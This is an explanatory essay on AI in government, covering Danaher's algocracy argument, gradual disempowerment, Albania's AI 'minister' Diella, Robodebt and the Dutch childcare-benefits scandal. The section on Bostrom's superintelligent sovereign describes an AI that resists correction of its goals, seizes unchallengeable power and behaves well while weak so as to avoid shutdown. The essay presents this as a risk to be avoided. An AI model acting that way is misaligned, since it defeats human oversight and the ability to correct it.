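# Should AI systems take over functions of government and policymaking?

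## The arguments for and against government by AI

Government by AI is the use of artificial intelligence for work that ministers, legislators, judges and civil servants have done until now. It ranges from a minister asking a chatbot to summarise a report, which delegates very little, to a state letting software choose who wins its contracts, which delegates a good deal. The idea comes from the long tradition of technocracy, rule by experts that is supposed to be justified by its results, and it meets many of the same objections. Think tanks, political philosophers and researchers on AI risk have all joined the debate, but they often mean quite different amounts of delegation.

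### Five degrees of delegation

1. *AI advises.* Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has spoken of using chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure ideas, according to the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch.
2. *AI drafts.* The company behind Legislaide, a policy-research tool, told a panel at Harvard's Ash Center that it had cut research and drafting for a single bill from between three and six months to a few days.
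3. *AI decides subject to human sign-off.* An official must approve what the machine proposes before it takes effect. The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), imagines a tax system that sorts through financial data and issues court summonses, which officials then choose to carry out or not.
4. *AI decides alone.* Danaher's real example is a facial-recognition system that revoked driving licences in Massachusetts.
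5. *AI holds office.* Albania has given the title of minister to Diella, an AI system for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services.

Even at the lowest degree, it can be hard to find out what the AI contributed. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom-of-information request about Wildberger's chatbot use, it was told that the minister does not use chatbots in an official capacity. It also recounts how observers worked out the formula behind the Trump administration's tariffs and noticed that several chatbots give the same formula when asked how to "solve" a trade deficit, though AlgorithmWatch calls the connection unprovable. This uncertainty is a problem for accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong and bear consequences for it.

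### Good results and the right to rule

A person or system can make a good decision without having the right to make it. A stranger who would invest your savings better than you do still has no right to control them. *Legitimacy* is political philosophers' term for the right of a government or procedure to make decisions that bind people, and they disagree about where it comes from.

Danaher sorts views about what makes a procedure legitimate into three groups. Pure instrumentalists hold that a procedure is legitimate to the extent that it produces good outcomes, such as less crime or more well-being. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can know the ideal outcome in advance, so they ask whether the people affected can understand the process and take part in it. Mixed views count both outcomes and procedure. Danaher holds a mixed view because each pure view has ugly implications. Under pure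 instrumentalism, a court could treat witnesses cruelly whenever cruelty made its verdicts more accurate. Pure proceduralists would have to accept that a respectful process could be legitimate even if it predictably led to disaster.

Much of the disagreement over AI in government is about how much weight to give efficiency and public accountability. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Reimagined State*, a programme from the think tank that the former British prime minister founded, promises "speed, adaptability and a relentless focus on outcomes". mySociety's *AI and government* (2025), from a British civic-technology charity, argues that governments must both provide efficient services and use AI in ways that the public can understand and hold to account.

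### The case for handing over more

The case for AI begins with the faults of human officials, who tire, work limited hours and treat identical applications differently. Some also take bribes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns against AI-run states but gives a fair account of their attractions. Software can analyse data around the clock, put new regulations into force almost instantly and apply them more consistently than a human bureaucracy. As long as its operators keep control of it, it does not build its own power base or sell favours.

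AI can also draw on more information than any official can. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an early-warning system gave the crisis managers of England's health service current and forecast figures for all 215 hospital trusts, down to individual beds. Danaher gives the example of tax collection, where agencies are short of staff and the staff they have cannot spot every connection between separate pools of financial records. An algorithm can search continuously for suspicious patterns. Danaher adds that in some fields statistical methods have long made better predictions than human experts.

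Another argument for government by AI is that it could be fairer. According to Danaher, the legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation protects minorities because it leaves less room for officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automated profiling comes from a privileged majority that could rely on human officials to scrutinize other people instead. Danaher does not fully accept the argument, because programmers must translate policy into code and can introduce their own biases. But a careful designer can look for bias in a program and reduce it, which is harder to do with a thousand caseworkers.

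Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could make legal decisions more impartial and help people get the public services they are legally entitled to, but did not propose that AI replace judges.

### The Tony Blair Institute's plan and its sums

The most detailed plan for an AI-run public service is the Tony Blair Institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* (2024), written with Faculty, the company that built the pandemic early-warning system. It describes a Britain in 2030 where each citizen has a digital assistant for dealing with the state and each civil servant works beside AI "co-workers". Ministers consult a "National Policy Twin", a shared model of government data and rules that can compare hundreds or thousands of policy options instead of the four or five that officials compare today.

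Individual systems would gain "earned autonomy", moving from shadowing staff to helping them and then to working alongside them. The institute thought this was already feasible for asylum casework. As safeguards for services that act before a citizen applies, it proposed plain-language explanations, a named official to complain to and a way to undo what the system did. Most of the plan stays within the first two degrees of delegation, advice and drafting. Earned autonomy would go further, and asylum is a hard place to start because a wrong refusal can do serious harm.

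The institute's newer *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (2026) adds a universal digital identity and a management style it calls "signal and steer", in which government sets thresholds and monitors live data instead of giving orders and sending inspectors. It predicts that a state will regain legitimacy if it delivers results. In this report's terms, that is a prediction about public trust, which a government can win without settling whether it has the right to decide.

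The 2024 report put the gain at an average of £40 billion a year. The National Audit Office, Britain's public-spending watchdog, had cited a government digital unit's finding that AI could automate about a third of tasks. The institute valued this at £58 billion a year and phased it in between 2025 and 2029, which gave a total of £199.7 billion over five years. The report describes this as the gain after costs but does not subtract its own cost estimate of £9.2 billion from the total, which would reduce the gain to about £38 billion a year. A larger problem is that the report's summary says AI could "improve" a third of tasks, while its costing chapter says AI could "automate" them, which is a very different claim.

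Two months later, the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) used a more detailed method and found that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save a fifth of staff time. The researchers then left out 2.3 million workers in short-staffed professions such as nursing, assuming that time saved there would go into less unpaid overtime and better care. That reduced the saving to a sixth of staff time, worth £41 billion a year in wages, or £37 billion after running costs. A government that used the whole saving to cut jobs could employ about a million fewer people.

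The Tony Blair Institute's researchers combined a task database called O*NET with British labour-force data and asked ChatGPT which tasks AI could do. In the full paper, they defend this as a kind of "wisdom of the crowd", since the model had learned from a vast body of human writing. As a check, they compared their estimates for two occupations, management analysts and project managers, with an experiment on similar work. The estimates, 24.7 and 19.5 per cent of time saved, were close to the measured result.

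Critics were scathing. The Taipei Times (2024) called ChatGPT a dubious source and accused Blair of keeping the hype about AI alive. The article *Tony Blair Institute comes under scrutiny for AI study* reports that the linguist Emily Bender likened the exercise to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. It also cites the journalist Aaron Bastani, who pointed out that the institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison of Oracle, a data-centre company that stands to profit from the investment the plan requires.

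Bender's comparison goes a little too far, because a random toy would not have matched the experiment. But the check covers only two desk jobs, the kind of work where language models do best, so it provides little evidence about prison officers or care workers. *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* (Werner, 2025) offers some outside support. It describes a study involving the Alan Turing Institute and the Office for National Statistics, which used a survey of how public servants spend their time and concluded that generative AI could support about 41 per cent of it. But AI can support an hour of work without saving the whole hour, so this does little to confirm the billions in estimated savings. The institute's main estimate also assumed AI would stay at its 2024 abilities, and AI has improved a great deal since, so the true figure could well be higher. Still,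 the institute's method gives little reason to trust any particular number.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Suppose that the savings are real and the decisions better. Danaher argues that something is still wrong. The argument takes its shape from the political philosopher David Estlund's work on *epistocracy*, rule by the knowledgeable. Estlund set out a line of reasoning that he found tempting and wanted to resist:

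(1) There are outcomes, independent of any procedure, by which to judge whether public decision-making is legitimate.

(2) In any society some people know better than others what those outcomes are and how to reach them.

(3) If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have sole or predominant authority.

(4) Therefore legitimacy favours concentrating authority in a knowledgeable elite.

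Estlund's answer is that a government must justify its procedures to people by reasons they can understand and could accept, and expertise alone does not do that. Danaher observes that the reasoning in (1) to (4) works just as well for machines. A state might favour an algorithm for the same reason it might favour an elite, namely that the algorithm seems to know better. Danaher's term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit human participation is *algocracy*, and the argument against relying on it is brief:

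(5) Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to comprehend them.

(6) Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.

(7) Therefore that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The argument concerns opacity, which is easy to confuse with secrecy. A system is *hidden* if the state collects or uses data without people's knowledge. The usual complaint about this is the loss of privacy, which disclosure largely resolves. An *opaque* system is one whose reasoning people could not follow even if they had all the information about it. Danaher illustrates opacity with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so that unrelated products lie side by side. Workers know what the arrangement is for but cannot find anything without the computer.

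Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than the general purpose of a system, for instance that it picks out likely tax evaders. In his view, a state that coerces people owes them the chance to examine and dispute the factors that led the system to select them, if not every line of code. Designers could in principle build systems open to that kind of scrutiny, but Danaher sees three obstacles. Companies and agencies use legal protections to keep their methods secret. Machine-learning programs form their own rules from data, and their makers often cannot explain a given output. Each program also runs on top of many others, so understanding one explains only part of the result.

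Danaher then considers two remedies. *Resistance* means blocking or dismantling the systems. This is impractical because they are already everywhere and increasingly hard to notice, and it would also lose their benefits in tax collection, energy use and perhaps fairness. *Accommodation* means keeping the systems while finding a way for people to stay involved, and Danaher examines four ways to do this.

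The first remedy is human review, which European data-protection law already required for some automated decisions. Reviewers cannot assess a process that nobody can interpret. If the law allowed only interpretable systems, ordinary citizens and judges would still depend on specialists to explain them, which would indirectly restore rule by the knowledgeable. The second remedy is to improve human thinking with drugs or implants, an idea from Danaher's earlier work. Modest improvements might narrow the gap between citizens and experts, but they would not let anyone follow a calculation over billions of data points.

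Another suggestion is that citizens should in turn use cameras and sensors to watch the authorities. This would give them more data but no better grasp of the reasoning. Finally, each person might have an AI assistant to interpret the state's algorithms. Danaher cites chess teams that pair a human with a computer, where the strongest players were sometimes poor partners because they overruled the machine too often. An assistant that works best when its user defers to it does not restore the user's part in the decision. Merging human minds with computers might restore it, but this is speculative and could dissolve the individual citizen whose participation it was meant to preserve. Danaher tentatively prefers legal review combined with some form of enhancement, but has little confidence that the enhancement will arrive in time.

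### Two replies to Danaher

One reply is that human bureaucracies are opaque too. Few people could explain how a ministry decided their case, and officials cannot always explain their own judgement. Danaher grants that citizens already defer to experts, but sees this as a compromise to improve on. He expects large-scale data processing to widen the gap between those who control the systems and those who live under them.

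Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, give a fuller answer, though they were not writing about Danaher. Bureaucracies sort people into crude categories such as "married" or "Irish". People know which category they are in, so they can dispute it, organise around it or press for a change in the rules. American lenders once refused loans to whole neighbourhoods, most of them poor and Black, and anyone could see this on a map. The individual credit scores that came next were harder to fight collectively. Some lenders' models now use signals as faint as a phone battery's average charge, and people do not organise around a category like that.

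Farrell and Fourcade admit that bureaucracies often ignored the complaints they received. Their point also has less force against software that applies published rules, whose decisions may be easier to contest than an official's hunch. The reply therefore succeeds against premise (6) for some systems. It does badly for systems that learn their own categories, and much of the case for AI rests on those systems' superior predictions.

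The other reply disputes premise (5). If an algorithm reliably prevents more crime or gets benefits to more of the people who need them, perhaps that gives it all the authority it needs. Danaher uses the example of the cruelly treated witness to answer the unqualified version of this view. On a mixed view, however, lost participation is one drawback among several, and a large enough gain could outweigh it. Danaher accepts this and ends by asking whether people could live with the trade-off. The outcomes also have to be good, and someone has to be able to notice when they are not, as the victims of Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, learned. Participation is partly a way of finding errors, so even an instrumentalist has some reason to want it.

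### Gradual disempowerment

Learning to make AI fully understandable would weaken Danaher's objection but not that of Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that AI could erode people's influence over the state even if every system were transparent and did exactly what its operators asked. Their argument is based on the reasons states look after their people.

Elections are one reason governments listen to their citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think that the state's need for its people may matter more. States need workers to run the economy and the administration, taxpayers to fund them and soldiers to defend them. Drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed rulers to found schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs human police, who may refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues find the opposite pattern in "rentier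 states", which live on oil or similar income. These governments have less need to tax their citizens, so they can listen to them less and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

AI would weaken each of these ties. If machines do most of the work, most tax revenue comes from AI profits, and educating citizens no longer pays for itself. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the state's dependence on soldiers and police who might disobey. If AI drafts and interprets the law, citizens may need AI to find out what the law is. Governments would take each step for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival state. Elections could continue throughout, with politicians choosing among options that AI prepares and carries out, but ignoring voters would have fewer and fewer consequences for them.

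Attempts to repair the damage could make it worse. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would be comfortable but dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend limits on AI autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and faster, more representative democratic processes, but say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

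Their argument complicates the case for AI administration. An official with no independent power and no private convictions will not take a bribe, but it also will not refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out society's capacity to fight back. In Jedlička's reading, they extend present trends and include only feedback that makes matters worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that history suggests otherwise, and borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people still decide whether to go through. People also react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. Fear of displacement by AI could set off strikes, new political movements or open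 conflict well before the displacement is complete.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do address why people would not notice and organise. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, that countries which held back would lose out to competitors, and that AI surveillance could stop protest early. The two sides differ largely over timing. Resistance is strongest while governments still need workers and soldiers, and Jedlička's mechanisms could operate then. Kulveit and colleagues are most persuasive about what happens if that period passes without lasting safeguards.

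Norway also weakens the comparison with oil states, because it has drawn a large oil income for decades and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still taxes its people's work and relies on them to staff the state. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive one of the changes Kulveit and colleagues describe, but nobody has yet seen a country go through all of them together.

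### The limiting case: a superintelligent sovereign

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the most extreme form of government by AI in *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished a *sovereign*, an AI that pursues broad goals in the world on its own authority, from an AI that answers questions or one that carries out a command and waits for the next. A sovereign that became powerful enough could form a *singleton*, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single highest decision-making agency. A world government run by humans would also be a singleton.

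The case for such a ruler is the most extreme form of the case for AI administration. A superintelligence would know more than any cabinet and could foresee a policy's effects much further ahead. A singleton could also solve problems that rival states handle badly, such as arms races, because no competitor would remain to take advantage of its restraint. The lack of competition would also remove one of the pressures behind gradual disempowerment. The singleton's designers would not have to write down the correct morality in advance. Bostrom discusses AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then act on that.

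The danger is that an AI ruler could have a slightly wrong goal. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a grin because that is the simplest way to do it. Human rulers also misread their instructions, but they eventually die, and voters, courts, rebels or foreign powers can remove them sooner. A sovereign AI would have reason to prevent any correction to its goals, because it would then stop pursuing its current ones. If it had already formed a singleton, no outside power could overrule it.

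The more people doubt a government's aims, the more valuable it is to be able to dismiss it. This counts against an AI sovereign even for someone who cares only about results. Testing the system first would give only limited reassurance. Bostrom points out that a system with bad goals could behave well while it was still weak enough for people to switch it off.

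## Albania's AI minister

Diella, the AI that Albania calls a minister, is very different from Bostrom's sovereign. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for documents and other public services. AKSHI, the state's information-technology agency, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Its name comes from the Albanian word for sun.

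On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join the new government as minister responsible for public procurement. Rama promised "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, a post on the critical blog The Albanian Mechanism, quotes this promise with some sarcasm. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and faces constant pressure to reduce corruption, so a minister that could not take bribes had obvious appeal.

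When Rama presented Diella to parliament, opposition members shouted and banged their fists on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha later sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice for the avatar without permission. The government denies any misuse.

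### The title and the decrees

Albania's president appoints the government by decree. A decree of September 12, 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and another on September 15 appointed the cabinet. Neither named an AI as a minister. They gave Rama the additional responsibility of setting up and running the "virtual minister" Diella, according to JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* ("It is not an official but an AI platform", 2026).

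Appointing the software itself would have been hard to reconcile with the constitution, which allows only people eligible for parliament, meaning adult Albanian citizens, to become ministers. Lawyers say that a minister must be a *natural person*, which means a human being rather than a company or other entity. The objection has practical force because the constitution also makes ministers personally responsible for running their departments, and software cannot resign over a failure or go to prison.

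The decrees at least make the prime minister responsible for Diella. In theory, this is stricter than the usual arrangement, because a prime minister can sack an ordinary minister over a corrupt tender but would have to take the blame for Diella personally. But a prime minister with a parliamentary majority is unlikely to lose office over one contract.

### How a tender would work

Suppose that the health ministry needs ambulances. Albanian ministries no longer run their own tenders, so a state body called the Central Purchasing Operator would buy them. Rama described most of what would happen next at a 2026 press conference, whose transcript the Albanian Government published:

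1. *Preparation.* Diella researches the market and does the work of drafting the technical specifications, such as what equipment each ambulance must carry. It also calculates the "limit fund", the most that the state will pay.
2. *Bidding.* Companies no longer have to collect certificates from different offices. Diella gathers their records from more than 40 public registries, and each company activates its file with a click.
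3. *Evaluation.* Diella reviews and evaluates the bids. Anyone with a complaint can go back to the start and check the whole process by hand.
4. *Award.* A human commission decides who wins.
5. *Delivery.* Diella helps to monitor the contract.

The fourth step comes from another speech by Rama, given no later than January 2026 at an event for the thirtieth anniversary of Albanian public procurement. According to the Albanian Government transcript, he said that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using the information Diella provides. This would put Diella at the third degree of delegation, where AI decides subject to human sign-off, even though its title of minister belongs to the fifth.

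The sign-off may be a weak check. In the same speech, Rama said that a very high percentage of the work would involve no human intervention. The same program would therefore help write the specifications, collect the supporting records and score the bids before a commission received them. The members would have little independent material to check the result against, and people tend to trust a machine's output. The manual review could make up for some of this, but only if a losing company suspected a problem and could afford to pursue it.

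### What Diella does now

There is no record of Diella evaluating a tender. The system that would let it do so did not exist in mid-November 2026, fourteen months after the announcement.

In the anniversary speech, Rama said that Albania was at "an advanced stage" of moving procurement to AI. At the later press conference, he said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had cleared them and that the government was ready to start building. In November 2026, he again said that the government was ready to begin work on the new system and that Diella was "preparing" to help with each step, according to the transcript in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The agency, which handles the government's communications, added that humans would still make the decisions.

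Officials have given conflicting dates for the launch. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported in October 2026 that Delina Ibrahimaj, the economy minister, expected procurement to start using AI that autumn. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* gives the minister's target as autumn of the following year, apparently 2027. The later date fits much better, since the government had not yet built the system in November.

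Diella's best-documented work as a minister is public relations. Jakes reported in the *New York Times* in January 2026 that the avatar had spoken at international conferences and become the face of Rama's campaign against corruption. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported that Diella presented the new procurement model in a video message in November. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported Rama's announcement that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, would soon join Diella.

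### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike the Diella provisions from both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. They also argued that this bypassed the rules for appointing ministers and upset the separation of powers. The court rejected their request by a majority on October 8, 2026 and published its reasons on November 9.

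The ruling is mostly about what the court has the power to review. The judges considered three of the kinds of case that the constitution allows it to hear. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces the court's statement in full.

The court can review whether general rules (*normative acts*) comply with the constitution. The judges held that the Diella provisions were not general rules because they addressed one person, the prime minister whom the president was appointing. The provisions also did not create any new powers or institutions by themselves.

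The court can also settle disputes between branches of the state over who holds which power. According to JavaNews, it accepted that the deputies' complaint about the president's role could concern such a dispute. But it held that the deputies could not bring the complaint, because they were not a party to the conflict and had not shown that the decrees infringed any of their own constitutional powers.

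Finally, the court can rule on whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, including that of minister. The deputies' objection that a minister must be a natural person failed because the judges found that, whatever the decrees' wording, there was no actual office-holder whose eligibility they could examine. According to the published reasons, Diella is an AI platform, not an official or a constitutional body.

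The judges, who noted that they had never before faced a case about AI, also drew a broader principle from the rule of law. They said that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible and accountable for exercising them. This could help anyone who later challenges a tender, because an official could not defend a bad award by saying that Diella had made it.

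But the decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports, and the court did not decide whether the president had the right to issue those provisions. It also had no working procurement system to examine. Nobody yet knows whether parliament must pass a law before software may score bids, how much of the work a commission must do itself for the decision to count as its own, or what a losing bidder is entitled to see. A commission that approved every recommendation within a minute would still have its formal powers, but the court did not say whether that would be enough.

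### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors, SPAK, carried out an operation against AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella. According to the Tirana Times, a court imposed restrictions on eight people, and AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and its deputy director were put under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect both of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's tenders.

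IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, describes allegations of kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that in 2025 members of the scheme kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and made death threats to force the withdrawal of appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. *Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders.*

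On August 26, 2026, police arrested Ergys Agasi, a businessman and former environment-ministry official whom prosecutors accuse of leading the group. Gazeta Jon's *Ergys Agasi, ‘koordinatori’ me ndikim në majat e pushtetit* (2026) reports that in September a court placed the head of the state intelligence service under house arrest and suspended her from office on suspicion of helping Agasi while he was a fugitive.

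Nobody has been convicted. SPAK has charged AKSHI's two former leaders, but in August 2026 it had not yet indicted any of the accused, the step that would send the case to trial. Albania's High Court has since released Karçanaj from house arrest, but she must report to the authorities twice a month and cannot leave the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still reporting to them on November 17, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026).

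### The claim that AI cannot be bribed

Nobody can bribe Diella with a wine box full of cash, but that matters only if Diella would replace the person who takes the bribe.

This is plausible for some kinds of corruption. Each certificate that a company has to submit gives an official a chance to lose it, query it or ask for money to overlook a problem. If the records come straight from the registries, those chances disappear. This is probably the best part of the plan, although it depends much more on linked databases than on AI. If petty bribery falls once the system is running, Diella may have contributed little to the drop.

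Specifications are harder to protect. A common way to rig a tender is to add a requirement that only one company can meet, such as an unusual engine size for those ambulances. Software that drafted specifications from market data and kept every version would make this easier to spot. But an official still has to tell the software what the ministry needs, and someone has to decide how to weigh price against quality. A corrupt official could ask for the unusual engine at that point, and Diella would then impartially evaluate every bid against a requirement that only one company can meet.

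Some people, including former Google head Eric Schmidt, worry about manipulation. Rama responds that every step will be auditable, that the system will meet all legal documentation requirements, and that anyone can review the process manually. This is a serious safeguard if it works as described. Paper tenders also leave records, but an investigator has to find them, and a log that the operators cannot alter would be a real improvement.

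The value of an audit trail, however, depends on what it contains and who may read it. To contest a score, a losing bidder would need to know the criteria, the data used and whether anyone had changed the settings. Danaher's complaint about opacity applies here. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that the government had yet to explain fully how Diella would oversee tenders. Some corruption would also never appear in the log. If the allegation about the entrepreneur is true, a complete digital record of those tenders would show only that a company had appealed and then withdrawn its appeal.

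Automation would also concentrate power. Albania runs thousands of procurements a year, and Rama says that they involve thousands of people who must all be honest and competent. If one system did much of their work, fewer people would be worth bribing, but each would be worth much more to a briber, since a small change to the scoring rules could tilt every tender in the country. Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania’s AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. Rama is legally in charge of Diella, but in practice control belongs to whoever runs the software, which until now has meant AKSHI. The government has founded a company, Albanian Digital Solutions, to work alongside the agency and recruit specialists for the project, but the government owns it outright, so it is not an independent check on the government's contracts.

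Calling Diella honest is an incomplete defence when prosecutors suspect the people who ran it, although the allegations against AKSHI do not prove that its officials would have tampered with the system.

Sula (2026) goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calling Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. The public evidence does not support that. Diella's development is not among the tenders under suspicion, and nobody has shown that the government created the avatar to hide those tenders. The milder charge of political theatre is much easier to defend, because Rama gave a chatbot a cabinet title, a costume and a speaking schedule more than a year before its procurement system existed.

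Rama's figures strengthen that charge. The share of Albanian procurement procedures in which the state negotiated directly with a supplier, without first publishing a notice, fell from 31 per cent in 2012 to 2.4 per cent in the latest full year. SIGMA, a programme that assesses public administration for the EU, scored Albania's procurement at 81 out of 100, the highest in the region. Albania made these gains before Diella had evaluated any bids. They do not rule out rigging, because someone can choose the winner in advance even when a tender attracts several bids. In November Rama compared procurement scandals to one failed operation that makes the news while 60,000 others succeed. But a failed operation is usually an accident, and prosecutors describe what happened at AKSHI as deliberate.

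The government could test its claim fairly cheaply before using Diella on a live contract. Once the software works, independent auditors could run it on the AKSHI tenders that prosecutors suspect, mixed with ordinary tenders, and publish which ones it flags.

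## Automated decisions in welfare, federal administration and courts

Diella has yet to evaluate a tender, but other governments have let software make decisions about people for years. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used a very simple program, is a well-documented failure. Between 2015 and 2019, the government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people under the scheme of owing money for benefits they had received.

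### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over the year. The Robodebt program compared the tax record with what the person had declared. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights it covered.

Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully declaring no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Dividing that by 26 wrongly assigns A$1,000 of income to every fortnight, including those when the worker earned nothing.

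Suppose the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and the state deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$400. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,200. A 10 per cent penalty brings the debt to A$5,720, none of which the worker actually owes.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who need benefits for part of a year have incomes that vary. It would still have worked here if the employer had given the dates of the job, but employers only had to name the financial year.

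People wrote the rule behind Robodebt, and it used no machine learning. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the rule's simplicity made the harm entirely predictable.

### What the Royal Commission found

Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the public inquiry's overview. Before Robodebt, officers checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year and could ask employers for exact pay records. From September 2016, the Department of Human Services sent 20,000 notices a week. People had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

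According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, 526,000 people received debt notices. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and officials had good reason to know that the method was unlawful. In 2014, government lawyers warned that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that how the department assessed income would not change. An appeals tribunal repeatedly held that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department corrected only those individual cases and kept using the method. It stopped raising debts this way only in November 2019, shortly before a Federal Court declaration against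 the practice.

Few individuals have faced consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* says there was too little admissible evidence to send either case to prosecutors.

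On June 23, 2026, a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt victims. This brought the scheme's cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News (*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The government had expected the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In September, AAP News reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026 (*Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that funded the lawsuit has gone to the appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

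### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model as partly self-learning, because it adjusted its own rules from experience. It used citizenship as one of its inputs and gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens, which Amnesty considers racial profiling.

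When the model selected parents, the authorities suspended their benefits and investigated them. Officials could not see what had produced a score. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, the authorities consistently refused to tell them.

The recovery rules could ruin parents financially, which the model could not do by itself. Parents could have to repay large sums at once because a signature was missing or because they had not paid their full share of the fees. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted an all-or-nothing reading of the law, under which parents who could not prove a small part of their costs lost the whole benefit. The fraud unit also had to recover enough money to cover its own costs, which gave officials a reason to pursue weak cases.

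The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Some lost their homes or jobs, and some marriages broke down. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Almost six years later, the Netherlands is still compensating the victims. Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament, counts 43,753 recognised victims at the end of 2025. Each receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, of which just over €1.7 billion went on these payments. Courts had set the agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

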